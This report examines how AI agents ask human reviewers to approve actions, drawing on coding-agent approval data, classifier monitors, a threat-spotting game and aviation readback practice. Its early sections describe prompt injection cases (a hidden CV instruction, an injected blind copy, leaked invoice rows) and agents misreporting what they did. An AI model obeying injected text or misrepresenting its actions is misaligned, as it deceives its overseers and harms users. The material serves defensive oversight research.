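# Constrained communication between AI agents and human overseers

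## What the reviewer must judge and what a constrained format is

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a browser or an email account. Many agents pause before a consequential step and ask a person, the reviewer, to approve or refuse it. Constrained communication is the proposal that agents should make these requests in a fixed format, with a restricted vocabulary, a restricted grammar or a set of fields to fill, instead of free-form text. Pilots and air traffic controllers already use prescribed phrases on the radio so that each side knows what to listen for. The reviewer of an agent's request must also catch cases where the agent is mistaken about what it is about to do or an attacker has steered it.

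### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

A language model produces only text, and other software has to turn part of that text, the tool call, into action. A tool call is the exact instruction the agent sends to a tool, with all its arguments. Under the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name and an input schema, which lists the tool's parameters and their types. A call to an email tool might have separate arguments for the addresses, subject, body and attachments.

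An approval prompt shows the reviewer a proposed action and waits for their decision. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found runtime approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined, and they note that one coding task can trigger dozens of prompts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and government agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists mandatory human approval among the controls that developers should build into an agent's workflow.

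Products differ in what the approval prompt contains. The Model Context Protocol recommends that applications ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user the tool's inputs before sending the call, but requires neither. A product can therefore follow the standard and show the reviewer only the agent's own free-text description of its next step. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points out that the reviewer then approves a description rather than the call itself.

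An agent's description of its actions can be wrong by accident, even when nobody is attacking. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of trouble with their agents and found 679, or 10.3 per cent, in which the agent had misrepresented its own actions. In one case, an agent reported a job done, but the user found that it had left one of 15 files unchanged. The percentage is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often agents in general misrepresent their actions, and most of these cases concern work already finished.

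An attacker can also make them diverge deliberately. In prompt injection, text in a document, web page or message steers an agent away from its user's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. This works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this weakness.

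In a hypothetical case, a finance manager tells an agent to send the company's quarterly report to its outside auditor. One of the files the agent opens contains hidden instructions, and the resulting tool call includes a blind copy to an address the manager has never seen. The approval prompt doesn't mention the blind copy and reads, "The quarterly report is ready. Shall I send it to the auditor?"

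### Three ways a review fails

The manager's review can fail in the display, in the reading or in the judgement.

This is already a display failure, because the prompt omits the blind copy. The harmful request and the harmless one look identical on screen, so even a careful reviewer cannot tell them apart. Showing the whole tool call would fix this case but not every case. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the request is harmful because of how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

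In a reading failure, the blind copy is on the screen, but the manager clicks "approve" without looking. This is likely because of habituation: people pay less attention to a prompt they see often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission prompt in each session, and a vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, and they blocked it less often as sessions grew longer.

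A judgement failure occurs when the manager reads the address and mistakes it for the auditor's archive. Evidence for this kind of failure is harder to isolate. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who could see the user's original restriction and a complete log of events still approved 39 of 120 harmful requests. That count presumably includes both people who skimmed the log and people who read it but drew the wrong conclusion.

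A constrained format most directly affects the display, because it can require a place for the decisive fact. It could help or hurt reading. A short message with the recipient always in the same spot takes less effort to check, but a message that always looks the same is also easier to approve without checking. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. The format can help judgement only slightly, for instance by printing the user's restriction beside the fact that bears on it, and the manager must still know or find out whose address that is.

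### Four degrees of constraint

A constrained format can be loose or strict, and the auditor request comes out differently at each degree.

**Free text**, the format of the prompt above, does not require the sender to state anything in particular. The prompt's two sentences are accurate, yet they leave out the address, the file and the blind copy. Free text also lets the sender apply pressure ("the auditor needs this by noon"). The Australian Signals Directorate advises developers to keep persuasive language out of tool descriptions, which agents use to choose their tools, because agents choose persuasively described tools more often. Reviewers may well be open to the same influence.

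**Prescribed phrases** are a stock of set expressions with gaps for names. The request might become "Request send quarterly report to auditor, external." The sender has to name an action, an item and a recipient, and say whether the item leaves the company, and has no phrase for pleading urgency. But "auditor" gives the recipient's role, not an address. The sender may also fail to mention a blind copy, either because the stock has no phrase for one or because the sender doesn't use it.

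**A controlled natural language** has a grammar, so a sender can build sentences that nobody foresaw. Kuhn (2015), in *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages*, defines it as a constructed language based on one natural language, with restrictions on words, grammar or meanings, that speakers of the natural language can still largely understand. He would also count most deliberately designed phraseologies as controlled languages, so the line between this degree and the previous one is soft. Suppose the rules allow one action per sentence, give "send" a single meaning and require full addresses and file names. The agent writes: "The agent will send the file Q3-report.xlsx to keller@harrowaudit.example. This address is outside the company." The manager can now check the address. The message still omits the blind copy, because a grammar doesn't require any particular sentence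 to appear. It also allows false sentences. Requiring the sender to list every recipient would help, but would make the language more like a form.

**Typed fields** are that form. Each field accepts only one kind of value, such as a list of addresses or a number:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Send email |
| To | keller@harrowaudit.example |
| Blind copy | backup@q3-sync.example |
| Attachments | Q3-report.xlsx (1 file, 212 KB) |
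| Purpose | Quarterly audit |

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar list for review screens: tool, operation, target, limits on quantity, destination and a short summary of purpose. The advantage over sentences is that software can reject a form if a required field is blank. The sender has to enter either an address or "none" for blind copies, and a program can detect a false "none" by comparing the form with the tool call. The sender can still leave out a lot, because the form has no field for a sheet of salaries inside the workbook or for the file's history, which was the whole problem in the report.csv case. The purpose field also still allows free text.

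How strict the format is and who fills it in are separate questions. If the agent fills in the fields, the manager is still reading the agent's description. An approval card has fixed fields that trusted software fills in from the tool call. Typed fields suit this because the call is already divided into typed arguments that a program can copy. Producing free prose from the same call would require fixed templates or a second language model, which could make mistakes. Even an accurate card protects the manager only if the system also provides binding, a guarantee that it executes exactly the action the manager approved.

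### Counting a reviewer's errors

Two rates describe how well a reviewer decides. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests the reviewer approves, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests the reviewer refuses. Either rate alone can mislead. A manager who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero, but also keeps the auditor from getting the report. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it "a surprisingly common mistake" to test people on only one kind of item and then compute their accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates, because if one request in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99 per cent of the time.

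Signal detection theory combines the two rates in a more useful way. Psychologists first used it to study how people perceive faint signals. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to language models acting as overseers. In the theory, each request gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Harmful requests give stronger impressions on average, but some harmless requests give stronger impressions than some harmful ones. The reviewer refuses any request whose impression passes a threshold.

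Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the two kinds of request are for this reviewer:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

The first share is one minus the miss rate, and the second is the false refusal rate. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell harmful from harmless. The reviewer's leaning, or criterion c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-scores. It is positive if the reviewer leans towards approval and negative if the reviewer leans towards refusal.

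The table gives invented results for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, partly adapted from a memory-test example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Because z is infinite at 0 and 100 per cent, the calculation adds one half to each count and one to each total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes this standard correction for tests of checking AI-assisted work.

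| Reviewer | Harmful approved | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0.0 | −2.6 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| Old format | 50 | 2 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| New format, more wary | 16 | 16 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| New format, better informed | 16 | 2 | 2.9 | +0.5 |
| More wary, but reads only half the prompts | 58 | 8 | 1.2 | +0.8 |

Both versions of the new format cut the miss rate from 50 to 16 per cent. In the wary case d′ is unchanged: the reviewer tells harmful requests from harmless ones no better than before, but refuses more of both. A stern warning might have had the same effect. Only the better-informed reviewer has gained anything from the format itself. Among 1,000 requests of which 10 are harmful, the wary reviewer would refuse about 158 harmless ones and the better-informed reviewer about 20, and each would let through one or two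 harmful ones.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a parallel from industry, where quality inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they have become less willing to call an item faulty, not because they have become less able to see faults. Helping them see faults better would therefore not address the cause.

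The reviewer in the table's last row judges exactly as the wary one does but approves every second prompt unread, and so has a lower calculated sensitivity and a stronger leaning towards approval. A low d′ therefore does not show whether a reviewer failed to read the prompts or misjudged them. To find out which occurred, an experimenter needs other evidence, such as the reviewer's answers to questions about what the prompt contained. Stanislaw and Todorov add that d′ is independent of leaning only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, an assumption that cannot be tested with plain approve-or-refuse answers.

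A neutral leaning is not always best either. In the formula from *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best threshold for refusing a request rises with the ratio of harmless to harmful requests and falls as misses become worse relative to false refusals. With 99 harmless requests for each harmful one, neutrality is best only if a right decision on a harmful request is worth 99 times as much as a right decision on a harmless one. Leaking the company's accounts to a stranger may well be that much worse than sending the auditor's report an hour late. But when the request is to rename a file, a reviewer is probably right to lean towards approval.

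## Command approval prompts in coding agents

A coding agent writes, tests and runs software on a developer's computer. It does much of this through a shell, a program that carries out typed commands, and a single command can rename a file or erase a disk. Developers answer so many approval prompts for these commands that companies and researchers can count what they approve, refuse and miss.

### What the prompt shows

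Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, includes a typical approval prompt. The title, "Bash command", names the tool (Bash is a widely used shell). A description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, `npm test`, appear below the title. The developer can reject the command, approve it, approve it and all later commands that start the same way, or approve it and switch to automatic review.

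Command approval prompts are closest to typed fields among the four degrees of constraint. Each item has its own place, and the command comes from the tool call, although the agent writes the description in free text. The command field is the weak point because it accepts anything a shell can run, up to a whole program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user had asked it to replace one word in one file. The prompt displays a chain of commands that checks whether the file exists, prepares an error message in case it doesn't, makes the replacement and searches the file for both words. A developer fluent in shell commands can work out the effect, which isn't stated anywhere in the prompt.

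Short commands can reveal less about their effects than long ones. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects in which an agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, to delete old build files and compile the program again. What `clean` deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. In one project it deletes a folder of build products, and in the other it deletes the source code and the version history. Unlike the finance manager's prompt, which left out part of the tool call, this prompt shows the whole call, but the call doesn't specify what will be deleted. An agent that edits a file through a built-in editing tool avoids this problem because that call specifies the change.

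### How often agents ask

Runtime approval is one of three common controls in agent products. Wang and colleagues found it in 15 of 21 products. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as the folders an agent may touch, and 14 let users write rules in advance. Every product had at least one of the three controls.

Products also differ in what triggers a prompt. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that three asked by default before writing a file inside the project. Claude Code runs many read-only commands, such as listing a folder, without asking, but a request to reorganise a program's login code can still produce a separate prompt for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

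The usual alternative to these prompts is to let a model decide. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The products tended towards one of two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic decisions that users could barely see or control. When they set a tool to "Needs approval" in Anthropic's chat application, the agent still created an email draft without asking. Users of such a product can't assume that the agent did nothing just because it didn't prompt them.

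### One dangerous command per session

The most direct test of these prompts is an August 2026 study by Anthropic, in which 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the dangerous command planted in their session. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no damage, because the experimenters had changed only the text on the screen.

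Anthropic's classifier, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A system that stopped whatever either of them objected to would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

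Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation would explain the testers' decline, and older research on security warnings found the same tendency. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who saw it late may have been hastier from the start.

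Developers at work might do better or worse than the testers, who may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic makes the classifier and published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default. The software developer Simon Willison agreed on his blog that constant confirmation wears people down, but noted that the classifier would have let 11 per cent of the commands through. He also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

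The commands in this test were deliberately dangerous, and subtler cases are harder for the classifier too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier trial in which the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It wrongly refused 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic gives a miss rate of about 86 per cent for the human testers, but no false refusal rate. Claude Code's users refuse 3 per cent of command prompts in ordinary use. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion c about +1.5, indicating low sensitivity and a strong bias towards approval. This is a rough guess, because it combines data from two different groups.

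Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded each one for harm and for whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Severe harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the automatically reviewed ones. Users at the time chose for themselves whether to use automatic review, and those who did may have been doing different work from those who did not.

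Since August, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started with automatic review by a classifier. The developer sees approval prompts again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent cannot make progress. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the remaining prompts may matter more than the ones the classifier has replaced.

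### Approved commands and rejected plans

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of command prompts, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier post. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The approval rate can't show whether users read the prompts, because if only one command in a thousand is harmful, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent.

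Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. Sixty-two per cent have either switched them off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still see.

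Developers describe their habits more favourably than the tester study suggests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests and let them choose several answers. Just under half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them and a fifth said they approve by default. About a third check which file the request names, and a quarter focus on the command or title. A third said they had become less careful over time.

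Claude Code can also present a plan of the work for approval before it starts, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. Users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so this rate does not show that they catch dangers in plans that they overlook in commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. Sixty-five per cent said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 54 per cent said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. A developer who rejects a plan because it rewrites too much code has read it and used judgement, but has not detected a threat. Anthropic also did not plant any harmful plans, so there is no miss rate for plans to compare with the one for commands.

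A plan also contains many steps. If users objected to 3 per cent of steps, each independently of the others, a 16-step plan would contain at least one objectionable step about 39 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't independent and plans vary in length, but the calculation shows that the two rejection rates could differ this much even if people read plans no more closely than commands.

Users may well still read plans more closely than command prompts. They see a plan before the work begins, and they are best placed to judge whether it describes the work they wanted. A command prompt interrupts them later, over a technical detail. A user who refuses a command may object to that command alone or to the whole approach, and Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users indicate which. Claude Code lets users attach a comment to a refusal, which can serve this purpose if they take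 the trouble to write one.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions closely. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61 per cent of the developers who carefully review most of the code an agent writes said that they often approve some type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who inspect line-by-line changes to the code reported reviewing several risky types of action more closely, perhaps because a list of changes gives them something concrete to check, or because they are more careful in general.

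### A game with 409,000 decisions

Alex Wauters built a browser game, introduced in scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, that gives the player 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. The results, in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The average player approved about a third of the threats, but the miss rate varied widely with the type of command:

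| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Plant a job that runs on a schedule | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Install a package with a lookalike name | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Print the user's cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat, approving it 64.7 per cent of the time. The command `npm run` followed by a name runs the script listed under that name in the project's settings file. In the game, the `analyze` script ran an ordinary analysis tool and also sent the results to an outside server. Players missed two similar commands, `npm run setup` and `npm run deploy`, 48.0 and 44.9 per cent of the time. The three commands together had a miss rate of 52.5 per cent, compared with 28.4 per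 cent for the other attacks that sent data out or ran hostile code.

The command didn't reveal what the script did, but the game showed the script's text in a log of the agent's work just above the prompt. Some players presumably never looked at the log, and others may have read the script without realising that its last part sent data away. The counts don't show how many players made each mistake. Reviewers can be worse off in real work, because some agents may edit files without asking. Such an agent could rewrite a familiar script and then ask permission to run it under the same name.

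Players also refused many harmless commands. They blocked 59 per cent of requests to fetch packages from a company's internal server and 43 per cent of requests to stop the program using a network port. They also blocked 45 per cent of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine step that uses the same command, `rm -rf`, as wiping a disk. Players could tell the two deletions apart, since they stopped most of the disk-wiping commands, but the command's alarming look evidently influenced them a lot. The familiar look of "npm run" probably made them less suspicious. Thirty-five per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

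Some of the scoring is open to dispute. Nearly half the players approved a command that prints the user's shell settings file. Wauters counts it as a threat because many developers keep passwords for online services in that file, but the command is harmless for a developer who doesn't.

The game's miss rate of about one third is far below the testers' 86 per cent, and the set-up may account for much of the gap. Players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34 per cent of the commands they saw, while testers did not know to look for threats and saw only one. Players therefore had good reason to refuse commands more readily. They also worked against the clock and lost several seconds after each mistake. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end of a game, which could reflect fatigue or a rush for last points. The game's figures are more useful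 for comparing types of command than for predicting how many threats a developer would miss at work.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about coding agents that destroyed, altered or leaked files or could be made to do so. In 158 of them, somebody suffered actual harm. The rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness.

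Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, a prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. Six reports involved both problems. One report concerned `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains.

These numbers don't measure how often prompts fail, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. They do suggest that a better display would have been directly relevant to the 31 reports, but could have helped in the other cases only if clearer prompts had persuaded people to leave them switched on. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts together drive users to allow everything. That is plausible, but the reports can't separate the two causes, and users tired of the number of prompts might switch off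 well-designed ones too.

### The comparison nobody made

The Anthropic study and the game each tested only one style of prompt, so they can't show whether people would have caught more problems if the command field had displayed the script's contents, or if a line had named the files at risk. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a controlled comparison with 113 people from outside software, but it varied who made the decisions and when, not how requests were displayed.

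The closest thing to a test of format was done on a model, Anthropic's classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's descriptions, its other prose or the output of its tools. This is meant to prevent the agent's arguments from causing a bad decision and to keep injected instructions from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool output back, the classifier did worse on the real cases of agents overstepping. When it was given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

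Anthropic suspects that the shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to make its actions look good. A human reviewer might also decide better without a description such as "Run the test suite" above the command. But the classifier can interpret a shell command without a description, while many of the people who approve these prompts may need one to understand what they are approving.

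## Standard phraseology and readback in aviation

Standard phraseology is the set of prescribed words and message forms for aviation radio. Pilots and air traffic controllers have used this constrained format for decades, and researchers have transcribed and counted thousands of their messages. The format has to work when many crews share one frequency, only one person can speak at a time, and a listener hears each message once, through noise and perhaps in a second language.

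### How a clearance is built

A clearance is a controller's permission for an aircraft to do something, often worded as an instruction. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) quotes one for an aircraft with the call sign Northwest 123: "cross ten miles west of Pullman at and maintain flight level 200." The controller says the call sign first to get the right crew's attention, then gives a condition (the point ten miles west of Pullman), a prescribed verb ("maintain") and a value ("flight level 200"). Flight levels are altitudes in hundreds of feet, so the aircraft must be at about 20,000 feet when it passes that point and then stay at that altitude.

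The words "flight level" matter as much as the number, because "two five zero" on its own could be a heading of 250 degrees, a speed of 250 knots or an altitude of about 25,000 feet. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009) analysed recordings for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the United States aviation regulator. In *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity*, they call such words anchors, which serve the same purpose as field labels on a form. They give "Down to two five zero" as a common kind of reply, which could refer to a lower speed or a lower altitude.

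Pronunciation also has rules. Speakers give most numbers digit by digit, say "niner" for nine to avoid confusion with "five", and spell names with a fixed alphabet. Some pilots on the FAA recordings read back the radio frequency 119.0 as "nineteen zip" or "nineteen nothing", which was correct but might have confused a pilot less fluent in aviation English. Place names cause more trouble than numbers because no fixed vocabulary covers them. Of the 112 times pilots asked controllers to repeat or confirm something, about two thirds concerned messages that named a place or a control facility. Prinzo and colleagues therefore recommend spelling out a name after saying it, so that the waypoint COBAD becomes "Cobad, Charlie Oscar Bravo Alfa Delta".

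A few words have a single permitted use. "Roger" means the speaker has received the message, and "wilco" means the speaker will also comply with it. A pilot who answers "roger" to an instruction has therefore not promised to carry it out.

Everyday radio speech is looser than the manuals prescribe. Cardosi notes that wording varies with workload, airspace and personal style. Prinzo and colleagues had to add phrases such as "good rate" to their scoring guide because controllers used them so often, although the FAA's phraseology order does not include them.

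### The readback loop

After a controller gives a clearance, the pilot repeats its essential parts along with the call sign. The controller compares this repetition, called a readback, with the original and corrects any difference. A readback error is a wrong repetition, and a hearback error is the controller's failure to catch it. Hospital staff use a similar readback for spoken orders.

Prinzo and colleagues illustrate the loop with an example in which a controller tells a crew to climb to flight level 230 and the pilot answers, "up to flight level two four zero". The difference is 1,000 feet, which is also the minimum vertical distance between aircraft in the training course that Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. If another aircraft is flying at level 240, the controller's check of the readback may be the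 last chance to correct the misunderstanding before the climb.

Readback depends on the pilot repeating enough of the instruction for the controller to check it. Under American guidance quoted in AVweb's *Say Again? #4*, pilots in the air should read back altitudes and vectors (headings that a controller assigns). A pilot who replies "roger" or clicks the microphone gives the controller nothing to compare with the instruction. Dassonville (2022), in *Improving Pilot-Controller Communication Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, recounts a case from Sofia in 2007. The tower told an Air France crew about an aircraft approaching to land and instructed them to keep holding short of the runway. The crew read back the traffic information but not the instruction to hold, and the controller did not ask for it. Several seconds later the Air France aircraft taxied onto the runway, and the controller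 had to order the arriving aircraft to abandon its landing.

A perfect readback shows that the pilot received the message correctly, but not that the instruction was safe or that the pilot will follow it. This limits any comparison with the approval of an AI agent's actions.

### The collision at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport on the Spanish island of Tenerife. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation history. A bomb at Las Palmas airport on the neighbouring island had diverted both flights to Los Rodeos. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway there, so the controllers sent both 747s along the runway. KLM flight 4805 went to the far end and turned round for take-off. Pan American flight 1736 followed, and the controllers had told it to leave the runway at the third exit. Low cloud hid both aircraft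 from the tower.

KLM needed two clearances. A route clearance, which crews call the ATC (air traffic control) clearance, tells them where to fly after take-off. A take-off clearance allows them to start down the runway. According to the transcript in the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the KLM copilot mentioned both in one message, saying that the flight was ready for take-off and waiting for its ATC clearance. The controller gave only the route clearance, but it contained the words "cleared" and "takeoff", in the phrases "cleared to the Papa beacon" and "right turn after takeoff". The controller also addressed the flight by the wrong call sign, KLM 8705.

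The copilot read back the route without giving a call sign and added, "we're now at takeoff". The captain had started the take-off while the copilot was still speaking. The copilot meant that the aircraft was taking off, but the tower, which had not cleared it for take-off, understood that it was at the take-off position. The Pan Am crew did not take the phrase as a definite sign of a take-off either. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first listened to the tower recording together, hardly any of them understood the phrase correctly.

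The controller answered "Okay" and, after about two seconds, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." At the same moment, Pan Am's crew was reporting that it was still taxiing down the runway. The two transmissions interfered, and the KLM crew heard them through three or four seconds of shrill noise. Shortly afterwards, the KLM flight engineer heard Pan Am say it would report when it was clear of the runway. He asked twice whether the other aircraft was clear. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, and the two aircraft collided about 13 seconds later.

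*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), from Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, attributed the accident fundamentally to the captain, who took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway, and wrongly reassured his flight engineer. The report listed "inadequate language" as a contributing factor, along with the drifting cloud, the simultaneous transmissions and the captain's worry about exceeding a strict new Dutch limit on working hours. The Aviation Safety Network's accident database quotes a different statement of the cause: a misunderstanding that came from "the mutual use of usual terminology".

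These two accounts suggest different remedies. If the crew and the tower used poor language, they needed more discipline, but if they used the usual terms and those were ambiguous, discipline would not have helped and the terms had to change. The transcript partly supports both accounts. The copilot's closing phrase was unclear even to experts, but the tower's route clearance seems to have been a routine message that happened to mention take-off.

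Better wording might have exposed the captain's mistake, but it could not have kept him from starting the takeoff, because he started before the copilot had finished speaking. If the copilot had said "we are taking off", the controller would have had up to half a minute to stop the aircraft. The readback loop offered no protection because it covered the route, not the dangerous remark that the copilot added at the end.

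The Spanish investigators recommended exact compliance with clearances, standard and unequivocal language, and keeping the word "take-off" out of the route clearance. International phraseology now goes further by having controllers say "take-off" only when they clear an aircraft to take off or cancel that clearance. In other messages, controllers and pilots say "departure". A crew that has not heard "take-off" can therefore be sure that it has no permission. The rule also excludes the tower's warning, "Stand by for takeoff", which would have sounded like permission if the noise had drowned out "Stand by".

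Reserving one word removes only one source of confusion. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) cites the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, where a crew mistook a message about its place in the departure sequence for permission to enter the runway.

### How often readbacks are wrong

Researchers working for the FAA analysed recordings of ordinary radio traffic to find out how often communication goes wrong, which accidents alone can't show. Cardosi's 1993 study covered en route control, which handles aircraft between airports. Her next, *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1994), covered control towers. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examined approach control, which guides aircraft near airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from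 Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) returned to en route control.

| Study | Controller messages examined | Wrong readbacks | Wrong readbacks left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, en route, 1993 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, towers, 1994 | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, approach, 1996 | 9,409 | about 1% of readbacks | 40% |
| Lennertz and colleagues, en route, 2017 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

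In the three studies with exact counts, controllers left 12 of 55 wrong readbacks uncorrected. Because wrong readbacks were rare, only about one message in a thousand ended with an uncorrected error. In approach control, the rate was nearer four in a thousand readbacks. The differences between settings may be due to chance, since there were so few errors. Controllers may also have noticed some of the uncorrected errors and judged them harmless.

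The share of errors left uncorrected resembles a reviewer's miss rate. The studies don't report how often controllers challenged a correct readback, which would correspond to the false refusal rate, so the controllers' sensitivity, d′, can't be calculated.

Errors also differ in their consequences. Eight of the nine errors in Kansas City involved a radio frequency, and a crew that tunes to the wrong frequency usually loses contact for a while. In the towers, the most common error was confusing the left and right runways of the same number, which could put two aircraft on one runway.

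Controllers corrected wrong call signs less often than wrong content. In the 1993 recordings, pilots answered 29 times with a different call sign than the controller had used, and controllers corrected only 39 per cent of these. Many were probably harmless slips, but a wrong call sign can mean that the wrong crew has accepted the instruction.

Prinzo and colleagues report much higher figures from 51 hours of en route recordings made in 2006. They count 71 per cent of 3,799 readbacks as faulty, but nearly all of these only left out an anchor such as "point" or "thousand". Wrong or transposed information appeared in 151 readbacks, or 4.0 per cent, which is still several times the rate in the other en route studies. Prinzo and colleagues chose periods of heavy traffic and checked each readback digit by digit, which may explain part of the difference.

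### Length and wording

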